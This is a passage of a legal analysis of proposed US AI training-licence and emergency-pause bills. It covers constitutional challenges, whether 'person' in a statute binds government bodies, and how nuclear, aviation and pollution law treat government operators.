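Developers would have a better chance under the First Amendment. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. The cases most helpful to developers arose in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech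 and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

These cases are weaker precedents than they look. The court in *Bernstein* withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, because the government relaxed its rules. *Junger* held only that source code gets some protection, and it told the lower court to consider what the code does as well as what it expresses. Both cases were also about text that one person writes and another can read, whereas people don't read a model's trillion parameters to learn what its author thinks. Publishing the weights of a finished model might still count as speech, because researchers study and build on them, but running the calculation that produces them is further removed from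 speech.

A developer could argue that the government may not suppress speech by restricting the materials needed to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers, and a developer could compare chips to ink. The comparison works only if a chatbot's answers are somebody's protected speech. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept that they are. Other judges may disagree, since users have a right to receive information whether or not a chatbot has rights of its own.

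Even if training counts as speech, a compute threshold is what courts call content-neutral, because it applies regardless of what the model will output. Courts usually uphold a content-neutral rule if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and deferred to Congress's prediction that China might exploit users' data. Similar deference would help the government defend a training licence. But the Court emphasised that its decision was narrow, and no foreign adversary controls the Texas company.

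The government would find some emergency orders harder to defend than a licence based on compute. If the Secretary stopped a model because it explains how to make a nerve agent, the order would depend on the content of the model's output, so a court would probably examine it more strictly. The government could still win, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Court let Congress forbid Americans to give terrorist groups even training in peaceful dispute resolution. An order against a model that has been breaking into computers would be easier to defend, because it targets conduct. In 1986 the Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from using a state law to close a bookshop where customers were engaging in prostitution.

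The Supreme Court also set procedural requirements for censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proof there, and that the court must then rule promptly. The July FRONTIER Act would probably fail these requirements if they applied, because it leaves the developer to sue and can prevent judicial review for 45 days. The bill's exception for constitutional claims may not help, since it covers claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional but arguably not claims that a particular order is.

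But *Freedman* does not govern every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for park events with more than 50 people without following the *Freedman* procedures, because the rule did not depend on what anyone would say. The city needed only adequate standards and ordinary court review. A training licence based on compute resembles the park permit. A requirement to get approval before publishing model weights is closer to film censorship, particularly if approval depends on the model's answers. The MONITOR Act is therefore more open to this objection than a training licence, even though a training licence would restrict the developer earlier.

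### Classifying AI research

The government could also slow training by making the methods secret. Today it can classify little of private companies' work, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which lawyers call "born secret" because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

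The main test of that rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. No appeals court ever decided whether the rule was constitutional.

A statute that made AI research "born secret" would be harder to defend than a training licence, because it would restrict ideas directly. It would also be less likely to work, because companies and universities in many countries have published much of what developers know about training large models. Nuclear weapons research, by contrast, began inside a secret government programme. If Congress wanted both measures, it would be wise to make them separable, so that a court could strike down the secrecy rule and uphold the licence.

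### Delegating the decision to an official

The Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, and a developer could argue that Congress had unlawfully handed that power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Supreme Court struck down statutes for this reason only in 1935. It has otherwise allowed Congress to delegate as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official.

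Some lawyers expected the Court to tighten this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case was about a fund that uses charges on telecommunications companies to subsidise telephone and internet service. Congress had set no maximum, so the Federal Communications Commission decided how much to collect. The Court upheld the system 6–3 because the statute specified what the money was for and whom it should serve. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, would have held that Congress had given away its power to tax.

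The FRONTIER Act's emergency power easily satisfies the majority's test, since the bill specifies the number of casualties, the amount of damage and the kinds of incident. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities is more open to challenge, because whoever applies it must decide how fast is too fast, and that decision could reshape the whole industry. In 2001 the Court said that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates a wider power, but in the same case upheld an instruction to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A limit on capabilities that Congress tied to a stated danger would probably survive too. A bare instruction to license training "in the public interest" would be riskier, although the Court accepted those words for radio stations in 1943.

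*Consumers' Research* is also relevant to private auditors. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to assess models. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an auditor that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary decides what to do. The Court approved a similar arrangement for the telecommunications fund, in which a private company calculated the figures and the Commission kept control. A law that let a private auditor block a release, with no official able to overrule it, would be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

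### Due process in an emergency

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. That usually means a hearing first, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court approved a power similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act. Federal inspectors could immediately stop a surface mine that endangered the public, and a mine operator who asked for temporary relief had to get an answer within five days.

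The FRONTIER Act allows a delay of 30 days, and the Supreme Court has sometimes objected to delays of that kind. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before holding a hearing, but objected that the law did not ensure a prompt hearing afterward. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. A developer under a 45-day order could face a similar problem.

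The government would cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official. But a grand jury had already charged that official with a crime, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified. A report from an independent verification organisation might provide similar assurance for a training pause. However, the Secretary does not need such a report to order a pause, and an order based only on the department's own suspicion would be easier to challenge.

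The 30 days would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because testing a new model takes longer than inspecting a mine and a mistaken release could do much more harm than a few idle weeks. The bar on ordinary court review is harder to justify. Congress could fix most of the problem by requiring a decision within five days, as the mining statute does, on whether the order should stay in force during the hearing. If the kill switch bill provided no hearing at all, its shutdown orders would be much more likely to be struck down.

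### Does a pause take the developer's property?

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A developer that wins a claim under this rule usually gets money, so the rule affects the cost of a pause more than Congress's power to impose one. That cost could still deter the government, because a pause could idle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

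The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. Under an earlier decision, a rule is automatically a taking if it destroys all of a property's economic value, and the landowners argued that the moratorium had done this while it lasted. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the ban ended and that automatic compensation would push planners into hasty decisions.

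Courts instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. These factors favour the government in a challenge to a training pause. A developer can still use its chips to run existing models or rent them to someone else, whereas a landowner who cannot build may have no other use for the land. Developers have also been asking governments for regulation, so it would be difficult for them to claim that a pause was unexpected.

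The Supreme Court did warn in *Tahoe-Sierra* that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A FRONTIER Act pause would exceed a year with its fourth 90-day order, which would bring the total to 405 days.

An older case is closer to a training pause. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered non-essential to close, so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The mine owners later sought compensation, but the Supreme Court refused it in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had never taken possession of the mines. The order was a wartime measure, but the ruling suggests that the government can stop a whole industry for several years without necessarily having to pay.

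Under the Takings Clause, a developer could not claim compensation for a model that does not exist, so to be compensated for a permanent ban on superintelligence, it would have to show that the ban made its chips or existing models nearly worthless. The SAFE AI Act raises a different takings question because it would put government evaluators inside companies. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. But it said that health and safety inspections are generally not takings, and the evaluators would probably fall under that exception as long as they kept to testing models for danger.

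## Whether a general licensing law covers the government itself

Suppose Congress passed a training licence law that survived all these constitutional challenges, with the main clause "No person may start a training run above 10²⁶ operations without a licence." The Texas company would have to apply for a licence, but the Department of Energy probably would not, because American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government. Courts in Britain, Canada and Australia apply a similar presumption to the Crown, the legal name for the executive government in those countries.

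### What "person" means in a federal statute

The Dictionary Act defines common words for all federal statutes. Unless the context indicates otherwise, its definition of "person" includes individuals, corporations, partnerships and several other kinds of private organisation, but does not mention governments. The original 1871 version allowed the word to cover "bodies politic and corporate", but Congress dropped that phrase three years later.

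The Supreme Court applied the presumption to a state in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens sued his former employer, Vermont's environmental agency, for billing the federal government for hours that he said its staff had not worked. He sued under the False Claims Act, which makes "any person" who submits a false claim liable. The Court held that a state is not a "person" under that provision. Overcoming the presumption required an affirmative sign that Congress meant to include states, and the Court found evidence that Congress did not. A neighbouring section on investigations expressly defined "person" to include states, but the liability section did not. The Act also imposed triple damages, which the Court regarded as a punishment, and courts do not readily assume that Congress wants to punish a government.

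The presumption can also work against the government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Postal Service had asked the patent office to cancel a company's patent on handling undeliverable mail. The statute allowed "a person" to make that request, and the Court held, six to three, that a federal agency was not a "person". The Postal Service pointed out that other parts of patent law plainly use the word to include the government. The Court counted at least 18 uses, found that some included the government and some did not, and applied the presumption. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the procedure's purpose of getting rid of bad patents was reason enough to let the government use it.

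In *Cook County v. United States ex rel. Chandler* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a county is a "person" under the same False Claims Act provision it had read to exclude Vermont, because lawyers had long treated municipal corporations as persons. A licensing law that applied to "persons" would therefore probably cover a city police department but not the state police.

### When the word has covered the government

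The oldest important exception is *Nardone v. United States* (1937). Federal agents had tapped liquor smugglers' telephones, although a 1934 statute provided that "no person" could intercept a call and reveal what was said without the sender's permission. The government argued that the ban did not apply to its own agents, and it lost. The Court explained that general words usually leave out the government when including it would take away one of its recognised rights or produce an absurd result. A time limit on lawsuits that would stop the government from collecting a debt is an example of the first, and a speed limit applied to a fire engine on its way to a fire is an example of the second. The Court found that neither reason applied to a law meant to prevent "injury and wrong".

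A year earlier the Court had taken a similar approach to a state. California ran a railway along the San Francisco waterfront, and the federal government sought a $100 penalty because one of the railway's cars had a defective coupling. In *United States v. California* (1936), the Court saw no reason to exempt a state business from a national safety law that a state could obstruct as easily as a private company.

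These two cases are the best precedents for applying a training licence to the government, since a model that escapes control is no safer if the government trained it. But both are much older than *Stevens* and *Return Mail*, and the executive got around *Nardone* within three years. In 1940 President Roosevelt authorised wiretaps of suspected spies, telling his attorney general he was sure the Court had not meant its decision to cover grave matters of national defence. A president who wanted the army to train a model without a licence could make a similar argument.

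Congress can avoid the argument by naming the government in the statute. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), Reginald Kirtz said that he had repaid his loan from a federal housing agency but that the agency kept reporting him as behind on his payments. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes "any person" liable for certain violations and defines "person" to include any "government or governmental subdivision or agency". All nine justices agreed that he could sue, because the definition explicitly covers government agencies.

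### Reasons for the presumption, and objections to it

The simplest reason for the presumption is ordinary usage, since few people would call the Department of Energy a person. A better reason is that applying a rule to the government can have consequences that legislators did not consider. Requiring the army to get a training licence would raise questions about secrecy, wartime delay and whether a commerce official should overrule a general. If Congress has to name the army in the statute, somebody is likely to raise those questions before the vote. The presumption also protects public money and property from loosely worded statutes. When applied to states, it reflects the respect that Congress owes to governments with their own voters.

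The opposing case is that a law's silence is poor evidence that legislators meant to exempt anyone. A legislator who votes for "no person may" could easily think the ban includes the government. The presumption also began as a protection for English kings, an awkward basis for a rule in a republic. It is not very predictable either, because courts look at context, as the 18 uses of "person" in *Return Mail* showed.

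The objection is most serious for safety laws. In 1984 salmonella killed 19 patients at Stanley Royd, a public psychiatric hospital in Yorkshire. Crown immunity protected the hospital from prosecution over conditions in its kitchens, and Parliament removed the health service's immunity from food law two years later. The Parliament that passed the food law probably had not considered hospital kitchens and chosen to exempt them. The presumption may have forced a debate, but only after people had died. Legislators therefore have reason to settle whether a training licence law binds the government before they pass it, rather than trust judges to apply *Nardone*.

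### The Crown in Britain, Canada and Australia

The British rule is the strictest of the common-law versions discussed here, apart from Canada's. A statute binds the Crown only through express words or "necessary implication". In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), a prisoner with health problems wanted the prison service to treat the ban on smoking in public places as legally binding in his prison. The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that the ban did not bind the Crown merely because it would protect more people if it did. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment with evident reluctance, noted that Parliament could easily have added a section binding the Crown, as it had in other statutes.

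The smoking law did list prisons among the places that ministers could exempt, which suggested that Parliament expected it to apply there. But some British prisons are run by private companies, which are not part of the Crown, so listing prisons made sense even if the law did not bind the Crown. A British law on training licences could produce the same split between Crown and non-Crown bodies. It would cover the University of Bristol, which hosts the Isambard-AI supercomputer, because British universities are not part of the Crown, but it would not cover the AI Security Institute, which belongs to a government department, unless it named the Crown.

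Canada has put its presumption into section 17 of the federal Interpretation Act, under which no enactment binds the Crown "except as mentioned or referred to in the enactment". In *R v Eldorado Nuclear* (1983), two government-owned uranium companies faced price-fixing charges, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that the competition statute did not bind them because they had acted as agents of the Crown. Parliament later extended the statute to Crown corporations that compete commercially. Canadian courts still allow a narrow exception where a statute would fail in its purpose if it did not bind the Crown. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a law protecting navigable rivers bound the province of Alberta, partly because provinces build so many of the dams and bridges that obstruct rivers.

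Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, would have expressly exempted federal government institutions, including some Crown corporations that might not have counted as the Crown. It would also have exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. This second exemption went further than the ordinary presumption because it would have covered a private company training a model under the defence minister's direction.

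Australia's High Court loosened its presumption that statutes do not bind the government in *Bropho v Western Australia* (1990). Robert Bropho, an Aboriginal activist, wanted to stop a state development corporation from redeveloping an old brewery on a sacred site in Perth. A heritage statute made it an offence for "a person" to damage such a site. The court held that this covered the government's employees and agents, because the Crown owned so much of the land in Western Australia that exempting them would have left the statute with little effect. But it thought a legislature would very rarely intend the Crown itself to be prosecuted. In deciding whether a general AI licensing law covers the government, an Australian court would probably consider how much large-scale training the government does. The argument from *Bropho* would be weaker if the government did hardly any.

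Some legislatures have reversed the presumption. An act of the Scottish Parliament binds the Crown unless the act says otherwise, and British Columbia has a similar rule with an exception for land use. Congress could do the same for all future federal statutes, though it would then have to write in every exemption it wanted.

### Who counts as a developer in the 2026 bills

The main definition in the July text of the FRONTIER Act uses "entity" rather than "person". It defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The U.S. House text defines neither term, and there are reasonable arguments for and against reading "entity" to include a federal agency.

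The best argument for including agencies comes from the bill's wording. The bill refers elsewhere to a "State, agency, regulator, or other governmental entity", so an entity can evidently be part of a government. It also refers to "each person or entity" that wants to become a licensed auditor, which suggests that "entity" is broader than "person".

But a court would probably conclude that federal agencies are not frontier developers. The section on emergency orders names "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States" when it limits what the government may do to developers. As in *Stevens*, a court would ask why the drafters did not also name the government in the definition of a developer. It is also unclear whether an agency that trains a model for its own use is "operating in" commerce. The sponsors seem to have had companies in mind. Representative Scott Franklin,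 a Republican co-sponsor, described the bill as focusing on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

State bodies are somewhat more likely to be covered. If a state university is an "entity", its state government might lose some control over it, because the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The bill keeps state rules on how state governments buy and use AI, but that exception does not mention training.

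The revenue tests exempt more public bodies from the bill's heavier duties. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in gross revenues and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years, counting its affiliates. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. They are also the only developers that need a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. This requirement is the closest the bill comes to a training licence, although the department does not have to approve the statement.

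A federal agency gets most of its money from congressional appropriations, which a court would be unlikely to call "gross revenues". A large state university easily passes the $50 million test with tuition and hospital fees, but few if any could spend $1 billion on AI in three years. If such a university did count as a frontier developer, it would have only the basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours and publishing a report when it releases a model. It would also be subject to emergency orders, which have no revenue test.

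The Great American AI Act draft applied a revenue test even to the basic tier. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a "frontier developer" had to have gross revenue above $50 million, which the state laws it compared did not require. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office puts the threshold for large developers at $500 million. A revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small companies, but it measures the size of a business rather than the danger of a model. A government agency with no sales could train the same model as OpenAI and fall below both thresholds.

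The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of "catastrophic risk", which leaves a further gap because the exclusion also limits emergency orders. If the army lawfully uses a company's model for a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage abroad, the Secretary of Commerce cannot stop the company on that ground. The exclusion probably covers accidents as well, because "lawful" describes the activity and not its result. If a model escaped from a federal laboratory that had lawfully trained it, the escape would arguably still be a risk from lawful federal activity. The exclusion does not mention the states, so it would not protect a state university.

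The exclusion also affects copies of a model that the government already has. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and "any other person" who knowingly acts together with them. Suppose the order stopped a company from operating a model that the Department of War was running on its own classified network. The company would have to stop helping, but the department might keep the model running, arguing that it was not a "person" and that its own use was lawful.

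According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised version from November added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. If an exclusion for lawful federal activity applied to that category, a federal laboratory could automate its AI research without creating a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense.

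The MONITOR Act requires approval only for release, so even if it covered agencies, an agency could train a model without approval as long as it did not release it. Another of Senator Schiff's bills, the HALO Act, addresses the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic surveillance, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). Because that bill names the Defense Department, it would be harder to read the MONITOR Act's general wording as covering the department too.

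According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would have models tested before internal use as well as before release. Its definition of a developer could therefore decide whether an agency's private model gets tested at all. The sponsors describe the act in terms of companies. "No industry gets to police itself," said Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, and her Republican co-sponsor Celeste Maloy spoke of "the companies building the most powerful AI systems". The sponsors can still change the wording, but if the final bill regulates "companies" or "developers" without naming public bodies, courts will probably read it as excluding federal agencies.

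### Five trainers under one clause

The clause at the start of this section has no revenue test and no exclusion for federal activity, so whether it covers the government depends only on who counts as a "person". The example is plausible. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip performed 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the machine would perform 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days.

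| Who trains the model | Does "no person" cover it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Yes | None |
| A company under a defence contract | Yes | An order under the Defense Production Act might excuse it |
| A contractor that runs a national laboratory | Probably | Whether the contractor or the department is doing the training |
| A state university | Probably not | *United States v. California* |
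| A federal agency's own staff | Probably not | *Nardone* |

A defence contract does not make a company part of the government. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a marketing firm had sent recruiting messages for the Navy, and one recipient alleged that the firm had sent them to people who had not agreed to receive them. The statute forbade "any person" to send such messages without consent. Nobody disputed that the Navy was exempt from the ban, but the Supreme Court refused to give the firm the same protection, because the firm had allegedly broken the Navy's instructions as well as the law. A contractor that trained an AI model without a licence because the army had expressly told it to would have a better defence. That defence would be stronger still if the army had placed a priority order under the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from damages and penalties for acts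 that result from complying with such an order.

The national laboratory is a harder case. The Energy Department owns Argonne, but a company set up by the University of Chicago operates it and employs the staff. Private contractors or universities run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories in this way. The contractor is a "person", and since its employees start the training run, it probably needs a licence. The department could reply that it is the real trainer, because it owns the machine, pays for the work and chooses the project. At the seventeenth laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, federal employees do the work, so the same run would probably need no licence. There is no obvious safety reason for that difference.

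Some contractors are public bodies. The University of California operates Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and in 1997 the Supreme Court held that the university kept its immunity as part of the state even when running a federal laboratory at federal expense. A licensing requirement for "persons" might therefore apply to Argonne's contractor but not to the University of California.

Whether the state university needs a licence depends on whether a judge follows *Stevens* or the California railway case. Lower courts have followed *Stevens* in holding that universities such as Wayne State in Michigan are not "persons" under the False Claims Act, because they are arms of the state. A training licence law is much more like a railway safety law than the False Claims Act, which favours covering the university. But criminal penalties would make a court more reluctant to include a state, and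 recent courts have taken the presumption against including states seriously. A court would probably exempt the university, but a company that trained the model jointly with it would still need a licence.

A federal agency's staff are individuals and therefore "persons", so under *Nardone* a court could hold that they need a licence even if the agency does not. But an agency can act only through its staff, so this would bind the agency indirectly, and the Justice Department is unlikely to accept this reading. In 1984 its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Neutrality Act did not apply to officials acting for the government, although the act makes it a crime for "whoever" is in the United States to launch a military expedition against a friendly country. The Justice Department would also decide whether to prosecute an official for unlicensed training.

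### A clause that covers all five

Congress could copy the Fair Credit Reporting Act and define "person" to include governments. That would take one line, but it would change every other sentence in which the word appeared. A clause that let "any person" sue a developer would let every federal agency sue too, and one that threatened "any person" with prison would invite a dispute about what it meant for the army. A separate term is safer:

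> (a) No person or public body may start or continue a training run above 10²⁶ operations without a licence.
>
> (b) "Public body" means any department, agency or instrumentality of the United States, including the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It also means any state, territorial, tribal or local government, and any agency, university or other instrumentality of such a government.
>
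> (c) Each person or public body that carries out or directs the run must hold a licence.
>
> (d) This section applies to officers and employees acting in their official capacity, to classified and defence work, and to work under a government contract or order. No other law excuses an unlicensed run unless that law expressly refers to this section.

Paragraph (b) covers the state university and the agency, as the definition in *Kirtz* covered the housing agency. Paragraph (c) requires both Argonne's contractor and the Energy Department to have a licence, so there is no need to decide which is the real trainer. Paragraph (d) deals with the agency's staff and with the company that has a priority order. The paragraph's last sentence is modelled on the July FRONTIER Act, whose emergency procedure can be overridden only by laws that expressly mention it. A later Congress could still override that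 sentence, since no Congress can bind the next.

The clause should also survive a challenge from the states. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that restricted the sale of drivers' personal information by state motor vehicle departments and private resellers. The law regulated the states as owners of databases and did not order them to regulate their citizens. A law that requires state universities to get a licence on the same terms as companies should be upheld for the same reason.

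Congress would have to address sovereign immunity in separate language. It would also have to decide who licenses the army. If the Secretary of Commerce does, the president oversees both the official who applies for the licence and the official who grants it, and could order the second to approve the application. Congress could make that harder to do quietly by requiring written reasons for every licence issued to a federal body, with a classified copy for the relevant committees. Pollution statutes have long named federal agencies much as paragraph (b) does, while nuclear law exempts much of the government's own work.

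## How nuclear, aviation, pollution and biosafety law treat government operators

Federal agencies have long run reactors, flown aircraft and buried hazardous waste, and the laws Congress wrote for these activities differ considerably on whether agencies need the same permits as companies. If the Secretary of Commerce licensed AI training, the secretary's power over a Defense Department training run above 10²⁶ operations would depend largely on which of these laws Congress had copied.

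### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids any "person" to operate a reactor without a licence, and it defines "person" to include any "Government agency other than the Commission". This exempted the Atomic Energy Commission, which made weapons material, owned the laboratories and licensed everyone else. Congress split the commission up in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, while the laboratories and weapons plants passed to what became the Energy Department and kept most of their exemption.

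The U.S. Code's *Exclusions from license requirement* also exempts contractors, who need no licence to build or run a facility "under contract with and for the account of" the Energy Department. A training licence law modelled on this one would therefore exempt the company that operates Argonne. The Defense Department has its own exemption for reactors that the president has authorised for military purposes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* (2026), that exemption extends to contractors who use such a reactor on the department's behalf.

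Congress put some Energy Department facilities under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing. The U.S. Code lists demonstration reactors that supply an electric utility or show whether a design is suitable for commercial use, storage facilities for high-level radioactive waste, and plants that make certain fuel for commercial reactors. Roughly, the department needs a licence where its work overlaps with the civilian nuclear industry.

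In the 1990s the department came close to giving up the rest of its exemption. An advisory committee concluded in 1995 that self-regulation had failed, citing widespread contamination at the department's sites. The department then agreed to trials in which the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) acted as if they regulated parts of the Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Savannah River sites. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) reported no significant obstacle to regulating similar non-defence facilities. OSHA found 75 violations of worker safety rules at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious, and calculated that the fine would have been $75,000.

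The Energy Department withdrew anyway, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told Congress in 1999 that the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits. The department estimated that the change would cost $7 million to $23 million at the three sites, and that Berkeley might need another $75 million. *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999), testimony from Congress's auditors, found that the $75 million was an old estimate for dismantling two disused particle accelerators. The laboratory had always planned to do that work, and its newer estimates were about half as high.

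The trials are good evidence that an outside regulator can oversee a government laboratory, but they did not include any defence sites. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the Energy Department on safety at those sites but cannot license them, warned that outside regulation there could cause delays that harmed national security. The board had some reason to oppose an outside regulator, since one might have replaced it. Still, the Defense Department would cite secrecy and delay in opposing a training licence, and the trials did not test either argument.

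More recently, the exemption has become useful to private companies. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order finding that advanced reactors under sufficient Energy Department control are, for now, research reactors and so fall under the department's authority (White House, 2025, *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing*). The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that three companies' reactors started up under its authorisation in June 2026. It is open to question whether a start-up's own prototype is really "for the account of" the department. The work may also help a company get a commercial licence later, because the NRC finalised a rule in October 2026 that lets applicants use test data from Energy and Defense Department projects (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

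If Congress copied nuclear law, the Secretary of Commerce probably could not regulate AI training by the Defense Department or by companies training models for it. This exemption would give AI developers a strong incentive to call their largest training runs government research. Congress could reduce that incentive by requiring a licence before anyone sold or released a model trained under the exemption, but that requirement would apply only after the training was over.

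### Public aircraft

Under aviation law, the rules for a government flight depend on its purpose. A "public aircraft" needs no airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its pilot needs no FAA licence. An aircraft owned by a federal agency, a state or a city qualifies while it does governmental work such as firefighting, search and rescue or law enforcement. It generally loses that status if the operator flies it for pay or carries passengers unconnected to the mission. The FAA judges each flight separately, so the same police helicopter can be exempt on one flight but not on the next.

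The armed forces' own aircraft are almost always exempt. A chartered airliner carrying troops is exempt only if the Secretary of Defense designates the flight as required in the national interest, which at least makes a senior official responsible for the decision.

Congress narrowed the exemption for government aircraft in 1994, a year after a state-owned plane crashed in Iowa and killed the governor of South Dakota and seven other people. Ordinary passenger flights on government planes now generally must meet civil standards. The same law let the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents involving public aircraft, except those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

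Exempt operators must still follow general traffic rules, such as those on right of way, because they share airspace with other aircraft. But since 2019 the FAA has made an exception that lets government aircraft on sensitive missions switch off the equipment that broadcasts their position. The army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, was not broadcasting its position that way, though investigators also found serious problems with the helicopter route and air traffic control.

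The exemption can also leave it unclear who is checking a contractor. In 2008 a helicopter carrying firefighters for the US Forest Service crashed in California, killing nine people. The contractor had understated the helicopter's weight, and the safety board blamed both the contractor and insufficient oversight by the Forest Service and the FAA. Similarly, an AI company training a model for the Defense Department could go unsupervised if Defense and Commerce each assumed that the other was checking the work.

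A training licence law based on aviation law would exempt a training run for a military purpose, but not a run whose model the department meant to offer to companies. Commerce could still enforce some rules on everyone, such as those protecting model weights from theft. Purpose is much harder to check for a model than for a flight, because an inspector can see who is on board a plane, while a general-purpose model trained to analyse intelligence reports can usually summarise contracts too.

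### Pollution permits and fines

Unlike nuclear law, pollution law gradually brought federal agencies under the ordinary rules. At first Congress only asked them to cooperate. By 1970 a Senate committee had concluded that they were "notoriously laggard" about reducing air pollution. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities obey federal, state and local requirements "to the same extent that any person" must.

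Kentucky thought this included getting a state permit. It asked for applications from army bases, a uranium enrichment plant, and two power plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company. All of them supplied or offered the information on the application form but refused to apply. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. It held that the facilities had to meet Kentucky's pollution limits but did not need its permission to operate, because Congress had not clearly required it. On the same day, the Court reached the same result for state water permits in *EPA v. California*.

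The difference matters because a state can revoke a permit. A state that has only the data can tell that a plant is breaking the limits, but it must find another way to stop it. Congress responded to the Court in 1977 by amending both statutes to mention permits expressly.

Ohio sued the Energy Department over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald and sought fines for past violations. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither the water statute nor the hazardous waste statute allowed those fines. A court could fine the department to make it obey an order, but not to punish it for past violations, because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from punitive fines.

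Congress responded to the Court's ruling within six months, but only for hazardous waste. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 allows both punitive and coercive fines against federal agencies, even for an isolated violation. It also lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue orders against other federal agencies after giving them a chance to confer with the EPA's head. Congress did not make the same change to the water statute, so the ruling still limits fines under that law.

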